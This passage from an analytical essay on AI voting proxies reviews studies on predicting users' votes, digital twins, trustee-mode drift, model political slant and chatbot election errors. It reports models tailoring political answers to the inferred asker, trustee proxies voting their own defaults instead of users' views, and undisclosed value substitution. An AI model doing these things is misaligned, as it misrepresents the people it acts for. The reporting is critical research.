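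A proxy also needs a way to abstain when it has too little information to predict a vote. *Agora* (2026), a system for teaching people to find consensus, uses a similar prompt to get predicted agreement and confidence from a model. Under that prompt, the model should return a score of zero if the proposal has nothing to do with the interview, but zero on the agreement scale also means total disagreement. In an election, such a rule could count a lack of information as a vote against the proposal, so a proxy should record abstentions separately.

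Suppose a ballot has 40 items. On 20 of them, a proxy has a 95 percent chance of matching its user's stated vote, and on the other 20 it has a 55 percent chance. If it votes on everything, about 30 of its votes, or 75 percent, will match. But if it can tell the easy items from the hard ones, it can vote on the easy ones, match about 19 of 20, and ask its user about the rest. A proxy with a 75 percent chance on every item would have the same overall accuracy but no way to choose which items to ask about.

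For this to work, the proxy's confidence has to be *calibrated*, meaning that about 95 percent of the votes it predicts with 95 percent confidence match the user's own. There is some evidence that this is possible. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (Fulay, Demir and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 study in which language models were well calibrated at predicting people's votes on new policy statements from their earlier votes.

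### The same outcome, or the same vote?

Some proxies would also speak for their users in discussions, where nobody expects them to use exactly the same words. *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) proposes that, in both voting and discussion, a representative should lead to the same collective outcome as the person would have. Requiring identical behaviour at each step would be too strict, since many differences in wording don't affect the result. Checking each step separately could also be too lenient, because small errors can build up over several rounds.

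In simplified form, their measure of how far a representative falls short is

gap = max over *m* and *v* of | E[*v*(outcome) with the person] − E[*v*(outcome) with the representative] |,

where *m* is a procedure for reaching a decision, *v* is a way of valuing the outcomes, and E is the expected value. The formula takes the worst case over whichever procedures and valuations the designer wants to cover.

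That choice matters for a vote. Let *v* be 1 if a measure passes and 0 if it fails. The gap is then |*q* − *r*| × *d*, where *q* is the probability that Maria votes yes, *r* is the probability that her proxy does, and *d* is the chance that a single vote decides the result. Suppose Maria is certain to vote yes and her proxy is certain to vote no, so that |*q* − *r*| = 1. On a committee of three where the other two members vote at random, *d* and the gap are both one half. In a city with 100,000 other voters who vote at random, both are about 0.0025, so by this measure the proxy represents Maria almost perfectly even though it votes against her.

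A designer can avoid this result by including a procedure in which the user's vote alone decides, because the proxy then has to match that vote, as in ordinary delegate mode. The outcome-based target is more useful for discussions and for checking what happens when proxies replace many people at once, because errors in the same direction then add up.

Jarrett and colleagues tested their idea on data from small British groups that had used the Habermas Machine, the AI mediator described in the previous section. They trained language models to criticise its draft statements in the members' place. Another model estimated that the resulting revised statements were about as acceptable to the people replaced as those based on their own criticisms, even when models replaced the whole group. The researchers did not ask the participants themselves. The trained models were also given each person's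 own opinion on the same question, so they didn't need to predict which side the person was on. Jarrett and colleagues intended the models for simulating discussions, and do not advocate using them to replace people in real decisions.

### The retest ceiling

No proxy can be expected to match every answer, because people don't always repeat their own. The *retest ceiling* is the share of answers that people repeat when researchers ask the same questions again a little later. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) measured it for 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewer spent about two hours talking with each of them about their lives and views. They then completed the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes and circumstances, and repeated it two weeks later.

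The current version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5, a language model from 2026, to predict people's answers to 150 survey questions. The first column of figures in the table shows how often each method gave the same answer as the person. The second divides this by the retest rate of 79.5 percent, which is how often people gave the same answer when asked again. The third shows how much of the gap between the score for always choosing the most common answer and the retest rate each method closes.

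| Basis of the prediction | Same answer | Share of the retest rate | Progress from most common answer to retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 35.0% | 44% | below zero |
| The most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Demographic details | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| The same, with a model trained on other people's answers | 75.2% | 95% | 79% |
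| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

The third column is a better guide than the second to what a proxy has learned about its particular user. Every method scores well in the second column because giving everyone the same answer already achieves 75 percent of the retest rate, so a score of 92 percent is less impressive than it sounds. In the third column, demographic details are almost useless, and an interview gets the proxy halfway to a perfect score.

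Raw accuracy is most misleading when nearly everyone votes the same way. Suppose 90 of every 100 users would vote yes on a school bond. A proxy that votes yes for everyone is right 90 percent of the time, even though it uses no information about individual users and is wrong about all ten who would vote no. On a closely divided measure, the same proxy would score about 50 percent. Accuracy on two measures therefore can't be compared unless each figure is reported with the score a proxy would get by always casting the most common vote.

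A very good proxy could beat the retest rate, although none of the methods in the table did. Suppose Maria is torn about a measure and would say yes on eight days out of ten. Her answers on two different days would match only 68 percent of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), but a proxy that always predicted yes would be right 80 percent of the time.

In the retest, about a fifth of the answers from Park and colleagues' participants changed in two weeks without any briefing or discussion. Some of the roughly 31 percent who switched in the Australian deliberative poll might therefore have switched without deliberating, but the analysis had no control group to show how many. One can't simply subtract one figure from the other, because the retest covered survey questions on many subjects, while the poll was about a much-debated referendum.

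### When personal data helps

Early work on political proxies had less personal data. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) includes an experiment from Brazil's 2022 presidential election that Gudiño-Rosero and two colleagues published in 2024. On a website, 267 people chose between pairs of policies, drawn from 67 in the programmes of the two main candidates, Lula and Bolsonaro. The researchers trained six language models on data from half the participants and tested them on the other half. The best model predicted 76.7 percent of the choices correctly.

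Most of the models also did better than a rule that assumes left-wing people always choose Lula's policies and right-wing people Bolsonaro's. When both policies came from the same candidate, so that this rule gave no answer, they were still right between 65 and 77 percent of the time. So they had learned something beyond party lines, but it may not have been specific to each person. The models had only details such as age, education and political leaning for each person in the test half, so two people with the same details would get the same predictions. A model could also do fairly well by learning which policies are more popular.

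A *digital twin* uses much more information to imitate one person. For *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave a language model each person's answers to more than 500 questions. They then ran 19 new studies on subjects from politics to luxury goods, and compared people's answers with their twins' on 164 outcomes. Accuracy measures how close a twin's answer is to the person's, so a twin that answers 6 on a seven-point scale when the person answers 5 scores 0.833. Correlation measures whether people who give higher answers than other people have twins that give higher answers than other twins.

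| What the model knew | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Demographic details | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Twins given hundreds of a person's answers were no more accurate, within the margin of error, than twins given 14 demographic details. The answers did help to tell people apart, but a correlation of 0.2 accounts for only about 4 percent of the variation between people. A proxy this weak would mostly cast the vote the model predicts for anyone with the user's age, party and other demographic details.

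Park and colleagues found much larger gains from personal data. Their newer model may explain part of the difference, but the closer match between their data and the questions they predicted probably mattered too. Most of the data behind Peng and colleagues' twins came from tests of personality, thinking skills and economic preferences, while the new studies were often about entirely different subjects. The Stanford interviews covered subjects close to those in the survey. Even after the researchers removed overlapping questions, participants had stated their answers to about one survey question in ten during the interviews, and had given some basis for inferring their answers to about four in ten more.

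Another part of the Stanford study supports this explanation. The participants played five games for real money, in which they decided, for example, how much to share with a stranger. The interviews and survey answers did not improve the model's predictions of these decisions. Its average error, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.29 with the personal data and 0.27 with only demographic details. Using the average choice as the prediction for every participant gave an error of 0.28. People's accounts of their lives and views helped the model predict their other views, but not what they did when money was at stake.

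A vote on a ballot measure is a choice as well as an opinion, but it usually requires little sacrifice from the voter, so it is probably closer to a survey answer than to a decision in a game played for money. Whether the profile covers the subject of the measure matters more. From interviews about family, work and politics, a proxy may learn a good deal about a user's views on abortion or taxes but almost nothing about their views on a water district.

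Polls suggest the same weakness. Morris, Leff and Enns, in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, report that simulated respondents came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of Donald Trump, but were off by as much as 12.8 points on newer or lower-profile questions. They published this with Verasight, a polling firm with an interest in showing that surveys still need people. Park and two of his co-authors have the opposite interest, since they founded a company that develops AI simulations. Still, the results agree on a problem for proxies, which is that a general profile is least likely to contain the answer for items at the bottom of the ballot, where people most want help.

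A proxy can compensate by asking a few questions about each unfamiliar subject, which doesn't have to take long. When Park and colleagues randomly deleted 80 percent of each interview, accuracy fell only from 69.4 to 67.1 percent. When they replaced the transcript with a list of key points, accuracy was 68.7 percent. So a short conversation on the right subject may help more than another hour spent discussing the user's life. The proxy could store a summary of it that the user can read and check.

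### Describing preferences or showing them

A user can tell a proxy what she cares about, or let it learn from her past votes. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compared the two methods using choices between lotteries. Each of the 267 people in the analysis chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them, and then made 13 new choices themselves. The researchers gave one agent only the earlier choices and another only the instructions, and checked how many of the new choices each agent predicted.

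The agent that saw a participant's past choices was right 74 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent for the agent that saw written instructions. Two past choices were enough to match the accuracy of the written instructions. Past choices worked better for about half of the participants, instructions worked better for a quarter, and the two worked equally well for a quarter.

The problem seems to be that people find it hard to describe their own preferences. When an AI wrote the instructions after seeing what the participant had seen, they worked about as well as the choices. This suggests an easy improvement. A voting proxy could draft a statement of its user's principles from her past votes and ask her to correct it.

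Participants also had to pick one of the two agents to act for them, and they did no better than chance at picking the more accurate one. They mostly picked the agent they believed was better, so their mistakes came mainly from misjudging the agents. A user's confidence in her proxy is thus weak evidence that it represents her. A better way to choose between two proxies is to let her vote on some items herself and see which proxy had predicted more of her votes.

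Votes are harder to predict than lottery choices. The new lotteries closely resembled the old ones, but last year's vote on a school bond may be little help in predicting this year's vote on rents. Past votes also contain mistakes. If Maria once voted for a measure because she misread it, a proxy that learns only from her votes will treat the misreading as a preference. Her own description of her views could help, because it may show what she was trying to achieve. If the proxy uses both sources, its designers must decide what it should do when they conflict. When they conflicted in the experiment, Claude was more likely than OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to follow the written instructions.

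### What happens when agents act unattended

On Habermolt, a public website, AI agents take part in deliberations for their users. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) reports on 140 deliberations with 159 agents and 2,404 written opinions. Each agent interviews its user and keeps a free-text memory of their views. The user can then send the agent to a particular deliberation, which starts an interview on the topic, or let it join deliberations on its own schedule. An agent acting on its own joins only when it judges that it knows enough about its user's views, and it writes its opinion from memory.

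The agents also propose group statements and rank one another's proposals, and a voting rule picks the winner by comparing the statements in pairs. When a new statement arrives, the site places it in the middle of every earlier agent's ranking. Until an agent next checks in, the count includes this default placement for a statement that neither the agent nor its user has read.

Low and colleagues measured how similar the opinions within each deliberation were, using a score that is higher when two texts are closer in meaning.

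| How the agent produced the opinion | Average similarity | Number of opinions |
|---|---|---|
| From memory, without the user | 0.745 | 766 |
| By an agent hosted elsewhere | 0.747 | 107 |
| After an interview on the topic | 0.649 | 33 |

Opinions written without a topic interview were more alike. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 began with the same phrase, "Technical safety governance is", although almost all of the agents had a substantial memory of their users. The agents hosted elsewhere presumably ran on a wider range of language models, yet their opinions were just as similar, so the cause is probably not a quirk of one model. Agents with nothing specific to say about the topic probably give the model's default opinion.

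Longer memories didn't help. Agents with more text about their users gave opinions that were, if anything, slightly more like the other agents' opinions (a correlation of +0.15). This fits the results on digital twins, since a long profile is of little use if it doesn't cover the subject.

The comparison is limited because only 33 opinions followed a topic interview, and people who ask for an interview may have chosen subjects on which they hold unusual views. Similar opinions can also be accurate if the users agree. Low and colleagues did not ask users how well each opinion matched their own, so their results are a reason for concern but don't show how often the agents were wrong.

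#### Few users correct their agents

Users can edit everything their agent produces, and a weekly email shows them the recent action that seems most likely to misrepresent them. But of the 91 users whose site-hosted agents had submitted an opinion, only 8 had ever revised one. The others may have been satisfied, or they may never have looked, which is plausible since agents are meant to save time.

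When a user revises an opinion, the agent usually updates its memory, which improves what it does next but doesn't fix similar mistakes in past deliberations. The user would have to find and fix those one at a time. The site also can't tell whether the user is correcting the agent or has changed her mind. A voting proxy would need to know, because a change of mind isn't evidence about whether its earlier votes were accurate. Since it couldn't take back votes in an election, it would have to ask for corrections before the deadline and show the user the few votes it was least sure of.

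#### Feeling represented

In another experiment, Anthis, Burke and colleagues asked people directly how well they felt an agent had represented them (*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, 2026). The experiment involved 746 Americans and compared three ways of dividing a budget among AI safety priorities. In the first, participants joined a discussion with four AI agents. In the second, an agent interviewed them and joined the discussion in their place. In the third, a single AI interviewed them and wrote the budget alone.

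Average satisfaction on a ten-point scale was 7.6 for taking part in person, 6.9 for sending an agent and 6.1 for the single AI. The researchers report that agents closed 68 percent of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and taking part in person, and 82 percent of the gap in perceived fairness. The 68 percent figure comes from a questionnaire given after each discussion. The same calculation gives 58 percent for the direct comparison of the three methods and 40 percent for ratings during the discussions.

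Participants generally agreed that their agent had represented their opinions accurately, but Ellis and Huang's participants showed that people can be wrong about this. Between the start and end of the process with agents, participants also shifted an average of 13.9 percent of the budget from some priorities to others, so an agent that perfectly represented the interview would no longer match its user by the end. Two agents that know their users equally well could still represent them unequally in a discussion, because the way an agent argues also matters. In a separate test with simulated users, agents instructed to write longer messages pulled the group's budget closer to what their users wanted.

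### Voting for people who don't vote

Proxies could make the most difference for people who would otherwise not vote, such as most small investors. When Vanguard piloted a menu of voting policies, only 2 percent of eligible investors took part. In *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives*, Fulay, Demir and colleagues propose giving each investor an AI proxy instead. They describe a design and a research programme but have not yet tested the design on investors.

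Each proxy would estimate the probability that its investor supports a proposal. The fund would then weight these estimates by how much each person had invested:

support = *v*₁*p*₁ + *v*₂*p*₂ + … + *v*ₙ*p*ₙ,

where *v* is an investor's share of the fund and *p* is the estimated probability. The fund could also round each probability to a yes or a no before adding them up, and the choice can change the result. Suppose three investors own 55, 25 and 20 percent of a fund, and their proxies put their chances of supporting a proposal at 55, 20 and 40 percent. The weighted sum is 43 percent. With rounding, the first investor counts as a full yes and the others as a full no, so support is 55 percent. A fund that votes all its shares with the majority would vote no in the first case and yes in the second.

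Keeping the probabilities makes sense for a fund because it preserves the proxies' uncertainty. A proxy filling in Maria's own ballot can't vote 55 percent yes, so it has to round to yes, ask her or abstain.

The low take-up is also a problem for the proposal because a proxy needs information about its investor. Fulay, Demir and colleagues recommend collecting background details, policy preferences and answers to open questions. People who didn't pick a policy from a short menu may not answer a longer questionnaire either. Without their answers, the proxies would have to rely on demographic details, which added almost nothing in Park and colleagues' study.

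For public elections, work on the idea has so far reached the stage of a large simulation. In *Generative AI voting* (2026), Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras used language models to imitate more than 50,000 voters in 363 real elections. The models' choices were fairly consistent with people's on simple ballots, but much less so when voters had to express preferences over many options. When some voters abstained, AI representatives could help restore a result that reflected the whole electorate. This worked best with proportional methods such as *equal shares*, which gives every voter an equal part of a public budget to spend on projects they support.

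Individual errors can cancel out in the total, so the simulation is better evidence that proxies can help a city reach a fair budget than that they can cast a particular resident's vote correctly. A test like this also has to rely on people who voted, because real abstainers leave no ballots to compare with the predictions. Abstainers may have different views from voters, or no view. Some may dislike every option on the ballot, and a proxy that voted for them would be casting a vote they had chosen to withhold.

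## Moving from the predicted vote to an informed vote

A proxy that predicts Maria's stated vote perfectly will vote yes on the rent cap, repeating her mistake about her own building. To reach her informed vote, a proxy has to add information, which it can do in three ways. In trustee mode, the model judges which vote would serve her. In *belief correction*, the proxy keeps the weight she gives each of her goals and replaces only her beliefs about what the measure would do. In *briefing prediction*, the model predicts how she would answer after reading balanced material.

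| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustee mode | A profile of the user and the text of the measure | The estimated benefit to the user of a yes and of a no | The vote drifts towards the model's own view |
| Belief correction | The user's value weights and evidence about the measure's effects | A score for the measure, and the beliefs that changed it | Wrong facts, or weights that aren't the user's |
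| Briefing prediction | The user's profile or earlier answers, and a briefing | A predicted answer | Simulated people change their minds differently from real people |

Belief correction follows the definition of an informed vote most closely because it keeps the user's values fixed. Briefing prediction imitates a deliberative poll without the discussion, so values may change along with beliefs. Trustee mode doesn't require the user's values.

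### Asking the model what serves the user

The main experiment on trustee mode is *From Delegates to Trustees*. Fulay and colleagues had GPT-4o write biographies of 100 imaginary American voters. Four models, all since replaced by newer ones, then voted on their behalf: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku. The policies covered ten contested topics, such as immigration and the minimum wage, and five on which experts largely agree, such as fluoride in drinking water. Each topic appeared in two opposite wordings, so anyone who said yes to one should normally say no to the other.

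The researchers first asked each model whether a policy would benefit society as a whole, without giving it a voter profile. The model's answer, treated as a vote, is the *model default*. As a delegate, the model predicted how each voter would vote. As a trustee, it scored from 0 to 100 how well the voter would fare if the policy passed and if it failed, and a formula turned the scores into a vote.

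There were two such formulas. The discounting formula splits the next 30 years into six periods of five years and adds up the scores *u* for each period:

total = *u*₀ + *αu*₁ + *α*²*u*₂ + *α*³*u*₃ + *α*⁴*u*₄ + *α*⁵*u*₅.

The simpler formula uses one short-term and one long-term score:

total = *α* × short-term score + (1 − *α*) × long-term score.

With either formula, the trustee votes for the option with the higher total, but *α* has opposite meanings in the two. In the discounting formula, an *α* close to 1 gives the distant future nearly as much weight as the present, while in the simpler formula an *α* of 1 ignores the long term. Fulay and colleagues treat 1 as the long-term setting when they report results by group, so they presumably reversed the simpler formula before averaging the two.

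The choice of *α* can decide the vote. One imaginary voter is a Republican manager who looks after her elderly parents. As a delegate, Claude predicted that she would vote against universal healthcare. As a trustee, it gave a yes vote 55 points in the short term and 70 in the long term, and a no vote 75 in the short term and 50 in the long term. With the simpler formula, the totals are 70 − 15*α* for yes and 50 + 25*α* for no. The trustee therefore votes yes if *α* is below 0.5 and no if it is above, but her biography doesn't indicate which value to use.

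On contested issues, trustees that gave most weight to the long term agreed with the model default more often than delegates did.

| Contested issues | Delegate agrees with model default | Trustee agrees with model default |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62% | 73% |
| Republican voters, all models | 19% | 62% |
| Independent voters, all models | 78% | 81% |
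| Democratic voters, all models | 92% | 86% |
| Income under $50,000, all models | 54% | 76% |
| Income over $100,000, all models | 73% | 78% |

The model defaults were mostly liberal, so Republicans had the furthest to move. Self-interest may explain some of the shift. A trustee that considers only what a voter stands to gain has good reason to vote for a universal pension on behalf of a Republican in poor health who supports her family, even if she opposes the idea on principle. This could also explain why the shift was larger for people on low incomes. But self-interest is a poor explanation for the results on immigration and meat, because it is hard to see how nearly everyone would personally benefit from more immigration or from people eating less meat. Average support for more immigration rose from 59 percent among delegates to 92 percent among trustees, and three of the four models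 voted, on behalf of practically every voter, that people should eat less meat.

#### Agreement with experts

On the five consensus topics, trustees generally agreed with experts more often than delegates did. Agreement rose from 68 to 87 percent for Republican voters and from 79 to 88 percent for low-income voters. Nearly all the trustees supported limits on carbon emissions, compared with about three-quarters of the delegates.

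GPT-4o-mini was the exception, because as a trustee it tended to vote yes on any proposal. It voted on behalf of every voter to allow genetically modified food, and on behalf of 97 percent of them to ban it. It also voted both to raise tariffs and to keep them low. Claude Haiku came close to doing this on genetically modified food. If the researchers had tested only one of the two opposite wordings, this mistake would have looked like strong support for that position.

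The rise in agreement with experts seems to be the best argument for trustees, but the experiment can't show that the trustees informed anyone, because the models' defaults on these topics already matched the experts, apart from one answer by Claude Sonnet. Suppose a voter opposes fluoride because she believes it is dangerous. A proxy that corrected this belief and kept her values might vote for fluoride, but so would one that ignored her and cast the model's own vote. Either vote would raise agreement with experts by the same amount.

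Topics on which the model's default was wrong could help distinguish a trustee that uses evidence from one that casts the model's own vote. If researchers supplied good evidence against the default, only the first would move away from it. A test with real people would be even better. Fulay and colleagues acknowledge that because the voters were invented, nobody can check whether the delegates predicted them correctly or the trustees served them well.

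### The political slant of current models

Drift towards the model default would matter less if newer models had neutral defaults. Standard questionnaires still typically place leading models on the political left, but Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, conclude that this is partly because the models adapt their answers to whoever seems to be asking. They put three sets of political questions to six leading models, varied only what the questioner said about their own identity, and analysed 30,990 responses. A model's default is therefore a range of answers that depends on the questioner.

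A proxy always has a good deal of information about its user. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) found that Claude and GPT gave explicitly anti-abortion answers only to some conservative users. A proxy that does this for a conservative user may seem to represent her, but it is relying only on what conservatives tend to think. It would be wrong about a conservative who supports abortion rights, just as the average vote of people like Maria can differ from Maria's own.

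GPT refused to answer 7 percent of the time, while the other five systems refused 76 to 100 percent of the time. Among the answers that took a position, Grok's were on average conservative and Mistral's liberal.

Refusals are not reliable either. In *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, McQue (2026) describes a test in which the American broadcaster NPR posed as a liberal, a conservative and an independent and asked five chatbots for voting advice in New York races. All five declined at first. NPR kept asking, sometimes adding that the user was in a hurry, and after two or three prompts all but Gemini gave lists of candidates to the liberal and the conservative. None gave a list to the independent, whose main concern was the cost of living. This may be because the chatbots could match only the other two users to a party. Anthropic said Claude's lists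 were responses to the criteria in NPR's prompts.

#### Votes on real referendums

Questionnaires cover general principles, but a proxy has to vote on particular measures. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026), language models voted on 48 Swiss referendums, and their votes were closest to the centre parties. Their agreement with the popular result ranged from 97.9 percent for GPT-5.4 to 60.4 percent for Grok. The highest figure may partly reflect memory of the results, which are public.

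Grok voted yes on only 3 of the 48 measures and Mistral on 8. Neither was significantly more likely to reject progressive measures than conservative ones. Both leaned towards voting no on these ballots, a bias that would not show up on a questionnaire that places models between left and right. A trustee built on a model like these could vote against nearly every measure on its user's ballot, and one built on a model like GPT-4o-mini could vote for nearly all of them.

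The study also varied how much information the models received about each measure. The models gave the same vote 81 to 96 percent of the time, and extra arguments did not consistently move them in either direction. The exception was Grok, whose share of yes votes rose from 6 to 25 percent when it received the full text. So a designer can't assume that a trustee's vote will reflect the evidence just because the prompt includes it. Belief correction reduces this problem because the model estimates only a measure's effects, and a fixed rule turns those estimates into a vote.

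### Replacing beliefs and keeping values

To simplify the arithmetic, suppose Maria now judges the rent cap by only two goals: helping tenants stay in their homes (weight 0.6) and the future supply of housing (weight 0.4). The proxy scores the cap's effect on each goal from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good), and a weighted total above zero again means a yes vote.

| | Effect on tenants' stability | Effect on future supply | Weights | Total | Vote |
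|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What Maria expects | +0.8 | 0 | 0.6 and 0.4 | +0.48 | Yes |
| Evidence that the cap helps tenants less and cuts supply | +0.4 | −0.9 | 0.6 and 0.4 | −0.12 | No |
| Evidence that the cap only cuts supply | +0.8 | −0.9 | 0.6 and 0.4 | +0.12 | Yes |
| The same evidence, with weights Maria didn't choose | +0.8 | −0.9 | 0.5 and 0.5 | −0.05 | No |

In the second row, Maria was wrong about both effects. Correcting her beliefs changes her vote to no without changing her values. In the third row, she was right about tenants and wrong only about supply, so she would still vote yes by a small margin.

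The last row uses the same facts as the third, but the proxy has given the two goals equal weight without telling Maria, which is *value substitution*. The proxy could truthfully tell her that the cap would reduce the supply of housing and that it had voted no, and she would probably assume that the fact explained the vote. This mistake is easy to make because equal weights look neutral, but Maria's informed vote is yes as long as tenants' stability has a weight above about 0.53.

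A proxy can keep the two kinds of change apart by calculating them separately. If *w* and *x* are the user's own weights and expected effects, and *w*′ and *x*′ are those the proxy uses, then

change in total = sum of *w*(*x*′ − *x*) + sum of (*w*′ − *w*)*x*′.

The first sum is the effect of new information, and the second is the effect of new weights. In the last row of the table, information lowers the total by 0.36, from +0.48 to +0.12. The new weights lower it by another 0.17, to −0.05, and only this second step changes the vote. In belief correction, the second sum should always be zero, and anyone who can see the weights can check this.

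#### Values hidden in the scale

Fixing the weights doesn't keep all of the designer's values out. Evidence about housing comes as numbers of flats and evictions, and somebody has to decide that a given loss of flats scores −0.9. Suppose another designer scores the same loss as −0.45. With an effect of +0.4 on tenants, the total is 0.24 − 0.18 = +0.06, and the vote changes from no to yes. Both designers used Maria's weights and the same forecast, but halving the score for supply changes the total as much as halving its weight would.

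The proxy can avoid this by asking Maria about concrete outcomes, such as how many flats she would accept losing from the rental market to keep 100 tenants in their homes. If her answer is 300 and the predicted loss is 500, she should vote no, regardless of the rating scale. Such questions take more effort than rating two goals, so the proxy might save them for measures where the result is close.

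#### When the evidence disagrees

Suppose some studies put the effect on tenants at +0.4 and others at +0.8, while all put the effect on supply at −0.9. Maria's vote changes from no to yes when the effect on tenants passes +0.6. Because the total is a weighted sum, the proxy can use the average forecast. If it gives the +0.8 figure a 70 percent chance of being right, the average is +0.68 and the vote is yes. With a 30 percent chance, the average is +0.52 and the vote is no.

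The model's slant can return at this step. A model that leans towards rent control may give more weight to the favourable studies, and one that adapts to its user may do so only when the user is a tenant. A designer can deal with the second problem by having the model estimate the effects before giving it any information about the user, so that a landlord's proxy and a tenant's proxy start from the same estimates. This won't remove a bias that affects every user alike, so the proxy could also run the calculation separately with each set of studies and tell Maria if they lead to different votes.

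### Do chatbots get the facts right?

Belief correction replaces Maria's beliefs with the model's, so it helps only if the model's are more accurate. Most of the evidence from 2026 concerns how to vote rather than what a measure would do. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) covers seven AI services' answers to common questions about close races in the American midterm elections. In an October sample, 13.9 percent of answers on voting logistics were inaccurate or outdated, and 5.9 percent could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. On voting questions, one in three of Claude's answers was wrong or outdated, compared with one in four of Copilot's and one in ten of ChatGPT's. Across all questions, including those about candidates, 5.1 percent of answers had at least one clear factual error.

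As McQue reports, Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active because part of the research used its developer interface. The nonprofit behind the study said it had compared this interface with the website and found similar results. The developer interface matters more for proxies because another company building a voting proxy on Claude would probably use it.

de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026), in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, found more problems in a test of six models in June. They asked ordinary voters' questions about ten states, and 29 percent of the English answers were incomplete, inaccurate or outdated. GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers 89 percent of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash 84 percent, while the other four scored between 61 and 66 percent. The researchers chose states where the rules had recently changed or were in dispute, asked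 each question only once, and used models that were available for free, so the figures are not typical of all questions or of the best models.

Web search alone does not prevent these errors. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched the web for 95 percent of prompts about the midterms. De la Fuente and colleagues tested the same model with web search on, and only 64 percent of its answers were accurate and complete. They also found no clear connection between the sources a model cited and its accuracy, so a user can't judge a proxy's facts by how many links it provides.

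Broader political questions may be harder. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a study in which nearly 36 percent of answers about elections from four chatbots contained at least one factual error.

Even a low error rate adds up when a vote depends on several facts. Suppose Maria's vote depends on five, and the proxy gets each one wrong 10 percent of the time, independently of the others. It will then get at least one wrong 41 percent of the time, or 87 percent if it gets each one wrong a third of the time. Many of these errors won't change her vote, but an error about whether the cap exempts her building might.

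The models did much better at rejecting false claims. When de la Fuente and colleagues asked leading questions based on misleading claims about elections, such as widespread fraud in postal voting, no model endorsed the claims more than 4 percent of the time. Models may therefore be better at correcting a well-known myth than at supplying an obscure local detail. The proxy can find many of those details in the text of a ballot measure and show its user the clause it relied on, but it has to look elsewhere for forecasts of what the measure would do.

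### Predicting the answer after a briefing

Briefing prediction avoids the problems of weights and scales because the model predicts an answer directly from a briefing. Researchers can also test it against deliberative polls. Two 2026 studies made such comparisons, and both found that simulated people changed their minds differently from real ones.

Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, used a 2017 South Korean poll on whether to finish building two nuclear reactors. They built 498 agents from real people's answers to the first survey, giving each agent the person's age, sex, province, occupation and party. The agents answered the same question, read short summaries of the arguments, answered again, and then debated in groups of six. The researchers ran this with six language models. The table shows support for finishing the reactors in the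 real panel and with two of the models, counting only those who took a side.

| | At the start | After information | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0% | 59.3% | 59.2% |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5% | 63.3% | 45.0% |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0% | 61.4% | 43.0% |

After reading the summaries, the agents running on these two models were close to the real panel, but they had become less supportive while the panel had become slightly more supportive. The middle column alone would make both models seem to have predicted the effect of information quite well. By the end of the debates, a majority of agents on each of the six models wanted to stop construction, whereas the panel still wanted to finish the reactors. Predicting no change from the panel's original figure would have been only about two points off.

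The debates made little difference. When each agent saw only its own previous statements, final support stayed within nine points of the result with a real exchange. How often agents changed sides depended heavily on the prompt. In a related experiment with invented Korean citizens, about half switched over three rounds of debate if the prompt didn't mention their starting position. Adding one line that restated that position sharply reduced switching in every model. A proxy that uses this method could therefore predict that Maria would or wouldn't change her mind depending on whether its designer included her stated vote in the prompt.

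*Before You Poll with LLMs* (Wali and Tayyab, 2026) tested five models against America in One Room, a 2019 event in Dallas. Each model simulated each of the 526 participants from 13 details such as age, party and income, and answered the survey questions with and without a balanced briefing. On five questions about supporters of the other party, such as whether they think clearly, the real participants' hostility fell by 0.21 points on a ten-point scale. Hostility rose by 0.50 points among the participants simulated by GPT-5.1. It fell among those simulated by Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3, but by five to seven times as much as among the real participants, and it hardly changed among those simulated by DeepSeek V3.

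GPT-5.1 did better on policy questions, which are closer to a vote, but its answers still moved the wrong way on 12 of 47. When the researchers replaced the briefing with encyclopedia articles about pasta, gardening and chess, the participants simulated by both GPT-5.1 and Gemini became less hostile by 0.75 points, more than three times the shift among real people after a weekend of deliberation. Irrelevant text can thus change a simulated answer, so a change after a briefing doesn't show that the model used the information in it.

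These comparisons put the models at a disadvantage in two ways. The real participants talked to each other and questioned experts, while Wali and Tayyab's main test gave the models only a briefing. The models also knew little about each person, whereas a proxy could draw on long conversations with its user. But more personal data may not be enough. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* tested digital twins that drew on people's answers to hundreds of questions. In one experiment, imagining a conflict in a group project moved people's answers by 0.44 points but their twins' answers by only 0.10.

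#### No test yet on individual votes

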